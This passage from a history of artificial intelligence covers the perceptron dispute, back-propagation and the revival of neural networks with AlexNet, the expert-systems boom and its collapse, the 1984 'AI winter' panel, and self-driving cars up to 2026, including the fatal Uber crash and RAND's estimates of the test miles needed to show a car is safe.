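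Rosenblatt continued his research until he died in a boating accident in 1971, but he never got the money for a large machine. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more funding well before *Perceptrons* was published. The office could offer $40,000 or $50,000, whereas ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or millions. ARPA had already chosen symbolic AI, and the National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) calls the agency's role in the field pivotal. A Cornell colleague blamed the Mansfield Amendment for Rosenblatt's last funding losses. Symbolic AI also had plenty of exaggerated publicity, so such publicity doesn't explain ARPA's preference. In 1970 *Life* quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, though he denied the quotation.

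Minsky had been arguing against perceptrons at conferences since the late 1950s, so his arguments could have done damage before he published them in *Perceptrons*. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) calls the book the final push in a dispute that was nearly over. Olazaran adds that the book was usually read as a proof that the whole approach was hopeless, and that this reading became official because symbolic AI researchers had become established and needed to justify their position.

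That explains the book's reputation well, but the thesis also makes the more doubtful claim that the winning side's technical superiority resulted from the dispute's ending and so can't have caused it. Olazaran's own evidence points to a technical cause. Widrow said that his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in training several layers, and Charles Rosen of SRI called the problem "most critical". A researcher quoted in Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* gives the same reason for the decline. Olazaran's interviews date from 1989, when the solution was well known, so hindsight may have coloured them. But Nils Nilsson of SRI had already written in 1965 that no efficient training rules existed for such networks. That failure probably led the groups to give up on neural networks, and the book then made it harder for anyone to return to them.

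### Back-propagation

David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made a way of training hidden units widely known in 1986. They were not the first to think of it. Seppo Linnainmaa had published the underlying calculation in 1970, and Paul Werbos had worked on its use for training since his doctoral thesis of 1974. The method, back-propagation, works like this:

1. Replace the hard threshold with a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. With a hard threshold, a tiny change in a weight usually has no effect on the output, so it gives no hint about which way to go.
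2. Run an example through the network and measure the error at the output.
3. Work backwards, one layer at a time, to find out how much the error would change if each unit's output changed slightly. A hidden unit's share of the blame is the sum of the shares of the units it feeds, each multiplied by the slope of that unit's curve and the weight of the connection.
4. Move every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat with more examples.

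In one of the 1986 demonstrations, a network with six inputs and two hidden units learned to tell whether a row of 0s and 1s was symmetrical, which no single unit can do. Nobody had specified what the hidden units should detect. Minsky and Papert had wondered whether someone would find a powerful convergence theorem for networks with several layers, like Rosenblatt's theorem for one layer. Back-propagation had no such theorem and can get stuck at a poor solution, but it worked well enough in practice to bring researchers back to neural networks.

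### Vanishing gradients and the second loss of interest

Back-propagation is harder in networks with many layers because the error signal, or gradient, can shrink on its way back. Each layer multiplies the signal by a weight and by the slope of the curve that relates a unit's input to its output. The standard S-shaped curve of the 1980s has a slope of at most 0.25, so in a chain of single units with weights of 1, each layer cuts the signal to a quarter or less.

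| Factor per layer | After 5 layers | After 10 layers | After 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000000000001 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 1.5 | 7.6 | 58 | 3,325 |

With a factor of 0.25 per layer, a training step that changes the weights near the output by 0.01 changes the weights ten layers further back by only about a hundred-millionth, so they barely move from their random starting values. A factor above 1 makes the signal explode and training become unstable. Sepp Hochreiter analysed the vanishing gradient in 1991, as did Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues in 1994.

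Networks with only a few layers could still do useful work, such as reading cheques for banks in the 1990s. But they now had strong competition from kernel methods, especially the support vector machine, which researchers at Bell Laboratories developed between 1992 and 1995. A kernel method adds new features to the data using a fixed formula and then fits a straight dividing line. For XOR, adding the product x₁x₂ as a third input is enough. The product is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so weights of 1, 1 and −2 with a threshold of 0.5 give the right answers. These are the same numbers as in the hidden-unit solution, but a person has chosen the extra feature instead of the network learning it. Training a support vector machine leads to a single best solution and doesn't depend on a random starting point.

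Statistical theory also seemed to favour simpler methods. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar estimate that it takes about 3,200 examples per weight to guarantee that a network's error on new data will be within five percentage points of its error on the training data. A network with 10,000 weights would need 32 million labelled examples, far more than anyone had in the 1980s. This estimate is for the worst case. Networks often did well with much less data, but nobody could explain why.

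### Research under other names

Both times, many of the people and much of the mathematics moved to fields with different names. Widrow's learning rule of 1960 became a standard tool of adaptive signal processing. Engineers used it to cancel echoes on long-distance telephone lines and later built it into modems. Richard Duda and Peter Hart, who had worked in the SRI group, published a standard textbook on pattern classification in 1973. In the 1990s and 2000s, much of the research on learning from data continued as "machine learning" or "pattern recognition", and some computer scientists avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because they didn't want to be seen as dreamers. Hinton and others revived networks with many layers from 2006, and the work became known as "deep learning".

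A count of grants or papers with "neural network" in the title would therefore exaggerate how much research was lost. But some was lost. No group of similar size succeeded Rosenblatt's, and researchers who kept working on networks in the 1970s mostly worked in isolation.

### ImageNet in 2012

A competition in recognising photographs made neural networks dominant. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had built ImageNet, a collection of millions of images labelled by people hired over the internet. From 2010 they ran a yearly contest with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each test image, and its answer counted as an error if none of them was right. The winners had error rates of 28.2 per cent in 2010 and 25.8 per cent in 2011.

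In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, of the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet contest with an error rate of 15.3 per cent. The next-best team had 26.2 per cent, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. The Toronto team averaged the predictions of several networks, some of which had trained on additional ImageNet pictures. Even a single network without that extra training had an error rate of about 18 per cent on a separate set of images. Within a few years almost every serious entrant was using neural networks.

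The winning network, later known as AlexNet, had eight layers of trainable weights and was mostly an enlarged version of an old design. Back-propagation had been well known for 26 years, and Yann LeCun had used it since 1989 to train convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns all over an image and so avoid Rosenblatt's problem with the square that moves. Three other things had changed:

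- *Data.* LeCun's best-known collection of handwritten digits had 60,000 training images in ten categories. ImageNet's contest had twenty times as many images and a hundred times as many categories.
- *Chips.* The team trained its network, with 60 million weights, on two graphics cards made for video games, which carry out many multiplications at the same time. Training took five to six days.
- *Methods.* The units used a simpler curve, max(0, z), whose slope is exactly 1 whenever the unit is active, so the slope no longer shrinks the error signal. The team also switched off half the units in some layers at random during training, a technique called dropout, which made it harder for the network to memorise the images.

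Krizhevsky and his colleagues thought faster chips and larger image collections would be enough to improve the results further. Much of what neural networks had lacked came from outside the field. Video game buyers had paid for the chips, and people who posted photographs online had supplied most of the data. Someone who judged the prospects of neural networks in 1995 only from research on them would have had little chance of foreseeing this.

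### Do mathematical limits explain the winters?

In a June 2026 paper, Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar argue that the leading methods of each period had mathematical weaknesses that made them vulnerable when funding and confidence fell. They identify three kinds of weakness: the method can't represent the task, nobody can afford to train or run it, or there are too few data for a useful guarantee. They say a method is in a "winter regime" when at least two of these apply at once. In their account, a method collapses only if it has such weaknesses, but the weaknesses aren't enough on their own, and economic and institutional factors also mattered.

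The mathematics is sound where it explains why a particular method stopped improving. XOR and parity show what a single-layer perceptron can't do however long it is trained, and vanishing gradients show why adding layers in 1990 often made results worse. The general theory is much weaker. Its central proposition lists three possible failures that follow when two of the weaknesses occur together, but each failure more or less restates one weakness, so a single weakness would be enough.

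The 2012 network, AlexNet, also fits the theory poorly. At 3,200 examples per weight, its 60 million weights would have needed 192 billion images for a guarantee, and it had 1.2 million. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1992 that finding the right weights is NP-complete even for a network of three threshold units, so no known method is fast in every case. That result still holds, yet people now train networks with billions of weights. By a literal reading of the definition, AlexNet had two of the three weaknesses at the start of the largest boom in the field's history. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar reply that later methods eased the limits in practice without removing them. That is true, but it means no one can use the theorems to predict which limits will matter.

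The paper's account also has problems with timing. Hidden units had solved the XOR problem in theory by 1961, long before interest returned. The paper counts residual connections, which let the error signal skip layers, among the breakthroughs that ended the winters, but they appeared only in 2015. It also assumes a general first winter in the mid-1970s, which Haigh's membership figures put in doubt.

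Minsky and Papert's parity result gave funders a good reason not to buy a much larger Mark I. Marshall Yovits of the Office of Naval Research, who had funded Rosenblatt, also thought that a large machine would have been pointless. Neither the proof nor his judgement applied to a network whose hidden layers could learn.

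## The expert-systems boom and the winter that followed

While neural networks were out of favour, much of AI turned to programs that contained a specialist's knowledge, which Lighthill had found more successful than general methods. One of his examples was Dendral, a chemistry program that Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford had helped to build. Feigenbaum and his students followed it with Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections. Both were *expert systems*, programs that reach conclusions by applying hand-written if-then rules based on human experts' knowledge. In the 1980s expert systems attracted more money than any earlier kind of AI.

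### How an expert system works

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base contains the rules, and the inference engine is a general program that applies them to the facts of a case. Here is a very small knowledge base for cars that won't start, adapted from a teaching example from the University of Hamburg:

1. IF the wipers work AND the lights work, THEN the battery is fine.
2. IF the battery is fine AND the starter turns the engine AND fuel reaches the engine, THEN the problem is in the ignition.
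3. IF the problem is in the ignition AND the distributor has no fault, THEN the ignition coil has failed.

Suppose a driver reports that the wipers and lights work, the starter turns the engine, fuel reaches it, and the distributor has no fault. The inference engine compares these facts with the conditions of every rule. Only rule 1 matches, so the program adds "the battery is fine" to its list of facts. Rule 2 now matches, so the program adds "the problem is in the ignition". This meets the last condition of rule 3, and the program concludes that the coil has failed.

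This is forward chaining, which reasons from facts to a conclusion. Mycin mostly worked backwards, starting from a possible conclusion and looking for facts that would support it. Either way, the program can list the rules it used, so a user can check its reasoning.

The inference engine contains no knowledge of cars, so people can reuse it for other subjects. Feigenbaum's group removed the medical rules from Mycin and called the remainder Emycin, a "shell" that others could fill with their own rules. Knowledge engineers interviewed experts, wrote rules, ran them on test cases and traced each mistake to the rule that caused it. According to Haigh's Communications of the ACM column *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Feigenbaum maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the decisions of a skilled professional.

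The program in the car example also has a typical weakness. A diesel car has no ignition coil or distributor, so if the driver truthfully reports no fault in the distributor, the program blames a part the car doesn't have. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observed that such programs concentrate on a single task and often don't specify the limits of their knowledge.

Someone could repair rule 3 by adding "AND the engine runs on petrol", but rule 2 would still lead the program to diagnose an ignition fault. The better repair is to change rule 2 and then check every other rule that uses its conclusion, which takes a minute with three rules.

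### XCON

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used the best-known commercial expert system. DEC's customers ordered its VAX computers as collections of parts, typically about 90 out of a possible 420. Some orders lacked an essential part, and others combined parts that didn't work together. Technical editors checked the orders by hand, which delayed production. DEC had tried several times to automate the job with ordinary programs and failed.

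John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began a rule-based program for the job in December 1978. He called it R1, and DEC called it XCON. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) recounts that he had five or six days of tutoring, read two manuals, and within four months had a program of fewer than 200 rules that could handle the simplest orders. For another four months, DEC's experts pointed out its mistakes and he corrected the rules responsible. One rule, in simplified form, was that if a disk drive with two ports was unassigned and two suitable controllers were free, the program should assign the drive to both.

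DEC tested XCON on 50 orders in October and November 1979. Six experts spent one to two hours on each result and found 12 errors in the rules. After McDermott's team corrected them, XCON configured all 50 orders properly. Because these were the same orders, the second result doesn't measure how often XCON would fail on new ones. According to Middlesex University's lecture page *Configuration with R1/XCon*, XCON was 95 to 98 per cent accurate and had processed 80,000 orders by 1986.

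XCON avoided Lighthill's combinatorial explosion. It applied about 1,000 rules to an average order, choosing from an average of three possible rules at each step, so a program that tried every sequence would never have finished. But the conditions in the rules nearly always identified an acceptable next step, and XCON had to try alternatives in only one part of the task.

DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Middlesex University puts XCON's savings at $25 million a year, and some popular accounts give $40 million as the total over six years. DEC had an interest in reporting large savings, since it sold computers to AI researchers and later entered the market for AI software. XCON was certainly useful, but the size of the savings is uncertain.

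### The cost of keeping the rules up to date

XCON grew far beyond the few hundred rules that Feigenbaum thought sufficient. The last column of the table gives the number of possible pairs of rules, which is n(n − 1)/2 for n rules.

| Date | Rules | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | fewer than 200 | fewer than 20,000 |
| June 1980 | 772, including 480 specifically about configuring computers | 298,000 |
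| After about a year at DEC | about 1,000 | 500,000 |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | 3.1 million |
| 1987 | 6,200 | 19.2 million |

Most pairs of rules never affect each other, so the work did not grow as fast as the numbers in the last column. But anyone who changed a rule had to find the few it affected among thousands, and a change that fixed one kind of order could cause errors in another. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter that draws on the experience with Dendral, warned that hand-built expertise is nearly impossible to keep consistent if it grows by small additions. It recommended working systematically with experts, but DEC did this and the problem still returned.

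Stephen Polit, who worked on AI at DEC, thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Polit writes in *R1 And Beyond* that most of the engineers who took over XCON were not AI specialists, and none of them knew the programming language it used. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain it. DEC then started a training programme, with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

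The computers also kept changing. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that 3,100 rules, about half the total, changed every year, or about 12 every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming so hard to change that DEC was rewriting it in a new language. Wright (1993) called the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid the most serious drawback of the approach.

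By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems, according to Haigh, who cites the DEC team's own account, *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*. If each cost the company $150,000 a year, which is only a guess, the total was about $9 million. DEC could afford that if it saved anywhere near as much as it claimed. A smaller company with a less valuable task would also have needed trained staff, when a shortage of AI specialists had raised their wages.

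### Where the money came from

In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set aside $850 million for the Fifth Generation project, a plan to build computers that could hold conversations, translate, interpret pictures and reason. American and European governments feared that Japan would overtake them in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles. Feigenbaum led a campaign for a large American response, which he compared to the space shuttle programme. He also co-founded three AI companies, so he stood to gain from the spending he recommended.

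The largest American response was the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Department of Defense spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. DARPA, which ran it, promised Congress military applications, including a self-driving vehicle. The plan assumed that existing methods for vision, language and expert systems would be ready for large-scale use once computers became faster. By 1985 DARPA had spent $100 million on 92 projects at 60 institutions.

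Britain's Alvey Programme began in 1983 with £350 million. European governments set up a joint programme called ESPRIT. American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), to compete with Japan.

MCC housed Cyc, the most ambitious AI project of the decade. Its leader, Doug Lenat, wanted to overcome the narrowness of expert systems by writing down the everyday knowledge that people take for granted. He estimated that encoding about an encyclopedia's worth would take 2,000 person-years, after which Cyc could learn the rest by reading. That is five years of work for 400 people. Haigh writes that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million, although these figures may be for the whole consortium.

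Cyc never reached the point where it could read and learn by itself, and a single consistent body of everyday knowledge proved impossible to build. A private company took over the project in 1994 as MCC was breaking up, and Cyc has since grown to some 30 million rules. Its results largely support Bar-Hillel's 1960 objection that nobody could write down everything a translator needs to know.

Private money soon followed. By 1985 companies around the world were spending more than $1 billion a year on AI, mostly on their own AI departments. Peter Hart and Richard Duda, formerly of the SRI neural network group, started a company in 1983, and Hart recalled that new companies seemed to appear every week. In *The Rise of the Expert Company*, Feigenbaum (1988) collected about twenty success stories, from Northrop and Du Pont to American Express, but a collection of successes doesn't show how many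 other companies tried and failed.

The products varied greatly in quality. Software Memories' *AI memories*, a personal account of the trade, recalls a man from United Airlines who claimed in 1984 that a pricing system the airline had built was bringing in over $100 million a year. It also recalls that Teknowledge, one of the main expert-system companies, usually demonstrated its software with a wine-selection program of about 40 rules. In *The HP AI Workstation*, Cagan (1986) described programming, speech and language technology that seemed close, but later remarked that most of it took several decades to arrive.

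### The 1984 panel on the "AI winter"

The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a panel at its 1984 conference on what would happen if the boom ended badly. The panel's transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), is the usual source for the phrase "AI winter". Drew McDermott of Yale (not the John McDermott who built XCON) opened with a worst case for the next five years. Self-driving vehicles would fail, and Strategic Computing would collapse with them. The Fifth Generation project would get nowhere, and Japan's government would immediately leave computing. Every start-up would fail, and Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all the other large companies would lose interest. Nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects.

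McDermott said that some people already called this the "AI winter", a phrase modelled on "nuclear winter", the global cooling that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. He thought neither this scenario nor a milder version was likely, but he wanted researchers to prevent it by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more worried about big business than about the press or the public. Large companies had set up AI groups full of people whose only training might be reading one book. Schank argued that when these groups disappointed company presidents, the presidents would complain to senior people in the Department of Defense, and research would lose its funding. He also thought researchers were neglecting the field's hardest problems because start-ups paid better than science. A DARPA official had told him that the agency had more research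 money than researchers to fund.

Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected many failures and an early shake-out among hardware makers and expert-system companies. But he thought there would be enough successes to keep people interested, and that government funding would continue and probably grow. When someone in the audience pointed out that DARPA had cut back speech research in the 1970s after a five-year project it considered a failure, Ohlander said there was no chance of that happening again.

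B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University predicted an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would be smaller but less fragile. He thought people were mistaking weak theories for strong ones and assuming that more rules and faster machines would solve the remaining problems. He recommended letting industry take over the simpler applications while researchers returned to unsolved problems.

John McDermott doubted that disappointed customers would withdraw their support. He thought people who got something useful, but less useful than they had hoped, would learn what the technology could do. A questioner asked him to name successful systems other than DEC's XCON. He named several, but he didn't know how widely companies used them or how much money they saved. His argument depended on customers getting something useful, and he had little evidence of that outside DEC.

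Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, also thought decision makers were more sensible than researchers supposed. He expected sensational stories about AI to fade once reporters found something else to be excited about, and he urged researchers to take public fears about jobs and privacy seriously.

### Lisp machines and the land vehicle

Specialised computers were among the first products to fail. Most American AI researchers programmed in Lisp, a language that ran slowly on the ordinary computers of the late 1970s. Two companies that grew out of MIT, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run it. By 1987 general-purpose workstations from Sun Microsystems and others could run Lisp just as well for less money, and some desktop computers could run it too. The market for Lisp machines, worth about half a billion dollars, disappeared in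 roughly a year.

Makers of Lisp machines competed with companies that sold to every kind of customer and could spend much more on faster chips. If a special processor runs Lisp four times as fast as an ordinary one, and ordinary processors double in speed every two years, the special processor loses its advantage in four years unless its maker improves it. The collapse was a reversal in sales, but users lost no abilities because they could run their Lisp programs on cheaper computers. Competition from hardware developed outside AI ruined these companies, though such hardware later revived neural networks.

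DARPA's autonomous land vehicle used video cameras, a laser scanner and navigation equipment to follow a paved road at about running pace. But an army needs vehicles that can cope with mud, shadows and open country. McCarthy had said in 1973 that the techniques for driving in ordinary surroundings were nowhere near ready, and faster computers alone did not change that. DARPA abandoned the vehicle at the end of 1987.

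Technical disappointment was only part of the reason. The Reagan administration was cutting budgets, and Jack Schwartz, who took charge of DARPA's computing office in 1987, dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and cut AI funding heavily. DARPA's leaders moved the money to high-performance computing for scientific calculation. With a larger budget, they might have kept a promising but unfinished vehicle. Some of the research continued in Carnegie Mellon's Navlab project, which later self-driving vehicles built on.

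Strategic Computing's other results were mixed. Its speech recognition research went well, and it produced DART, a logistics tool that the US military used in the 1991 Gulf War.

### Why expert systems failed and relational databases succeeded

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both started as bold ideas that many people thought impractical. University and industrial laboratories built impressive prototypes of both, start-ups with close university ties sold them, and the inventors of both won Turing Awards. Relational databases became standard in almost every large organisation, and Oracle, their best-known seller, is one of the world's most successful businesses.

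Haigh attributes the collapse to most companies' inability to build the skills they needed to use expert-system software. They had bought it to replace scarce experts, then found they had to hire new ones to maintain the rules. A database also needs trained staff, but every customer can use roughly the same product for payroll, stock and orders. An expert-system shell comes without rules, so its owner has to write and maintain a separate set for each task. This comparison of two technologies isn't conclusive, but it is evidence against the idea that exaggerated publicity or university start-ups were enough to cause the collapse.

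Surviving sellers of expert-system shells looked for new markets or turned to other kinds of software. The idea of writing rules separately from the rest of a program survived in business software, often as "business rules". Chandrasekaran had suggested in 1984 that some companies that set out to build an expert system might not end up needing one, because analysing the expert's knowledge could reveal that a few simple rules were enough.

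### How much of the worst case came true

Haigh writes that by the end of the 1980s the disaster was happening just as Drew McDermott had described. This is broadly right about the United States, but several details differed from McDermott's description.

| Worst case in 1984 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Vehicles fail and Strategic Computing collapses | DARPA dropped the vehicle in 1987 and cut AI heavily, but the programme lasted until 1993 |
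| The Fifth Generation project gets nowhere, and Japan's government leaves computing | The project ended in 1992 without meeting its main goals, but the government went on funding computer research |
| Every start-up fails | Most Lisp companies failed by the early 1990s, and some expert-system companies survived by changing their products |
| All large companies lose interest | Texas Instruments and Xerox left the Lisp business, but DEC still had 59 people on expert systems in 1989 |
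| Nobody can get money for AI | Money became scarce in the United States, but not everywhere |
| Researchers rename their projects | Many did, using names such as "machine learning" and "knowledge-based systems" |

The renaming of AI work had started before the winter, and a man from a large American company told the 1984 panel that his group of four was already trying to drop the term "AI". Ohlander was right about the shake-out but wrong about the government. Schank came closest to explaining what would go wrong. Poorly prepared company groups did disappoint their employers, though it is less clear that complaints from company presidents caused the cuts at DARPA.

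### How deep the winter was, and how long it lasted

Books provide the clearest long-run measure of interest. Haigh used Google's word counts for a large collection of English books and found that mentions of "artificial intelligence" rose steadily in the 1970s and then shot up in the 1980s. At its peak late in that decade, "expert systems" was as common as "artificial intelligence". Both phrases declined steeply in the 1990s, and "expert systems" declined faster. By 2010 "artificial intelligence" appeared less than a third as often as at its peak, and its use was still falling.

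These counts exaggerate any fall in research because they miss work that continued under other names. Grosz (2005), in *Whither AI*, recalls that from 1993 to 1995 the AAAI was still worrying about a winter, and the excitement of the mid-1980s was long gone. From 1995 to 2010, nobody won the Turing Award for work in AI.

Universities made AI a normal part of a computer science degree while the companies that sold it were failing. In 1968 the Association for Computing Machinery's model curriculum treated AI as an advanced option for a minority of computer science students. By 1991 its successor recommended that all computer science students learn some AI and robotics, though only for nine hours of lectures.

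South Korea was an exception to the general decline, with AI publications and funding rising steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Haigh points out that English-language histories have treated AI as almost entirely an Anglo-American project, and that the story may change as historians study other countries. South Korea's growth doesn't rule out a winter in the United States and Britain, but it makes a worldwide one doubtful.

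Historians disagree about how long the winter lasted. Haigh describes a two-decade slump, from the late 1980s until neural networks revived in the 2010s. A common chronology runs from 1987 to 2000, and some accounts put the low point in the early 1990s, after which enthusiasm generally rose. The dates depend partly on the measure used. Most of the company failures happened between 1987 and the early 1990s, but mentions in books kept declining until at least 2010.

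Some of the field's founders were still unhappy in May 2011, when MIT held a symposium on minds and machines. According to MIT Technology Review's *Unthinking Machines* (2011), the speakers harshly criticized the progress of recent decades and wanted a return to research driven by curiosity instead of narrow applications. Minsky asked why no robots could go in and fix the reactors at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant, where an accident had occurred two months earlier.

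## Self-driving cars from 2004 to 2026

When Minsky asked in 2011 why no robot could repair a reactor, Google had been testing self-driving cars on Californian roads for two years. Several of its engineers had learned to build them in races organised by DARPA, which had abandoned its own land vehicle in 1987. Carmakers and technology companies then promised driverless cars by particular dates and missed those dates. Several gave up after spending billions of dollars. A few carried on, and by late 2026 people in more than a dozen American cities could order a robotaxi, a taxi with no human driver.

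### The DARPA races

The American military had orders to make a third of its ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. *DARPA Grand Challenge*, an article on the first race, explains that DARPA looked beyond its usual contractors for help. The agency offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. Fifteen vehicles started on 13 March 2004. None finished, and the best covered little more than seven miles.

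DARPA announced a second race the next day and doubled the prize. According to DARPA (2014), 195 teams entered, and five vehicles completed the 132-mile course on 8 October 2005. Stanford's car, Stanley, won in just under seven hours. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Five robots finish DARPA racecourse* (2005) reports that two vehicles from Carnegie Mellon finished about 11 and 20 minutes later. All but one of the 23 finalists got further than the best vehicle of 2004.

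The desert course had no ordinary traffic or pedestrians, and the teams received the route as a list of coordinates shortly before the start. In 2007 DARPA held the race among other moving cars on mock streets at a disused air base, and six teams finished. That course still had no pedestrians or traffic lights. In 2009 Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams for the project it later renamed Waymo. The military missed its 2015 target.

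### Forecasts and outcomes

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, Google, 2015: his team aims to make sure his 11-year-old son never needs a driving licence, which he could get in four and a half years | At the end of 2019 Waymo gave driverless rides only to selected people in the suburbs of Phoenix |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2015: complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla's first paid robotaxi rides came in June 2025, with an employee in the car |
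| Ford, 2016: a car without a steering wheel, in mass production for taxi services in 2021 | Ford never built it |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016: most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Almost none were in 2021 |
| General Motors (GM), 2017: robotaxis in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022 |
| Waymo, 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguars within two years of production starting, enough for a million trips a day | In November 2026 it had 4,488 vehicles of all kinds |
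| Musk, 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla had about 1,000 in October 2026 |

People remember these forecasts partly because they failed, so they aren't a fair sample of what engineers believed at the time. In January 2017 Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, said that nobody in the industry was close to a car that could drive itself anywhere in any conditions. But the forecasts in the table came from people who were spending money to develop the cars. Most had seen cars drive themselves well for hours, which reveals very little about mistakes that might happen once in a million miles.

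### The 2018 death in Arizona

A self-driving car repeats the same few steps many times a second. Its sensors (usually cameras, radar and laser scanners) detect objects. Software identifies each object, predicts where it will go, and plans a path that avoids it. The car then steers, brakes or accelerates.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was steadily crossing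 the road. Uber's engineers had not designed it to handle pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

The software recognised 1.2 seconds before impact that the car was about to hit her, but waited a full second before acting. Uber had added this delay because the system raised so many false alarms, and braking hard for something harmless, such as a plastic bag, is also dangerous. The car was going at about 43 miles per hour (19 metres per second). Firm braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in about 26 metres, a distance it covered in 1.4 seconds at that speed. Braking 1.2 seconds before impact would therefore have been slightly too late to avoid her, but would have cut the speed at impact to roughly 15 miles per hour. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. The person behind the wheel was watching a television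 programme on her phone.

The laser scanner and radar had worked. The fatal mistakes were in the software and in Uber's decision to rely on one bored employee as the last safeguard.

### Why rare situations delayed the cars

Pedestrians commonly cross roads away from crossings. Rare situations are a harder problem because there are so many kinds of them. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd event, such as a mattress falling off a lorry or a funeral procession running a red light, and each occurs once in 100 million miles. A car will meet one of them every 10,000 miles on average, or about once a year for an ordinary driver. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by early 2016. At these rates they would have met only about 130 of the 10,000 kinds, and even after 100 million miles a fleet would still have missed more than a third of them.

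People cope with most such events because they know about mattresses and funerals from the rest of their lives. Bar-Hillel made a similar objection to machine translation, but a driving mistake is more dangerous than a bad sentence. *TeraSim* (2025), which presents a traffic simulator, reports about 6,000 tests of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. The software had perfect information about its surroundings, yet it crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. A commercial system should do far better than free software in its default form, but the result shows that accurate perception is not enough for safe driving.

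Operators also narrow the problem by mapping the streets in advance, limiting the service to certain areas, and having staff who can advise a car remotely. These measures help a car as McCarthy's cleared runway helped automatic landing, but every new city takes preparation.

### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, asked in 2016 whether companies could prove by test driving that their cars were safe. Americans then died in road accidents at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a self-driving car has the same death rate r, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is approximately

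e^(−rn)

To say with 95% confidence that the car is no worse than people, one needs this chance to be at most 5 per cent. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so rn must be at least 3, and

n = 3 / r = 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover the required distance. That distance rises to 435 million miles if there is one death and 578 million if there are two.

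Showing that a car is somewhat better takes much longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that it takes 5 billion miles to show a 20 per cent improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and the better car about 44. A count of 44 varies by chance by about 7 (its square root) in either direction, and 95 per cent confidence requires a gap of 1.645 times that, or about 11, which is the difference between 55 and 44. The paper objects that this method, which is based on the normal distribution, is inaccurate when there are few fatal crashes.

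Another objection, from Driverless Future, is that RAND counted deaths instead of fatal crashes, although one crash can kill several people. There were 32,166 fatal crashes and 35,091 deaths in the year it uses, so counting crashes would lengthen the test by about 9 per cent. The length of the test also depends on the human death rate, which changes. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which shortens the test to 224 million miles. A more serious objection is that the formula assumes the car stays the same throughout the test, but companies update the software all the time.

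Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving before selling cars, and none of these objections changes that. But injuries are much more common than deaths. At Driverless Future's rate of 56 injury crashes per 100 million miles, 5.4 million miles without one would be enough to establish safety with respect to injuries.

### Uber, Argo AI and Cruise give up

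Uber stopped testing for nine months after the Arizona death. In December 2020 it handed its self-driving unit to a smaller company, Aurora, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal.

Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen financed, closed in October 2022 without having had a disaster like Uber's. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, said profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off, and the company shifted its spending to driver-assistance systems.

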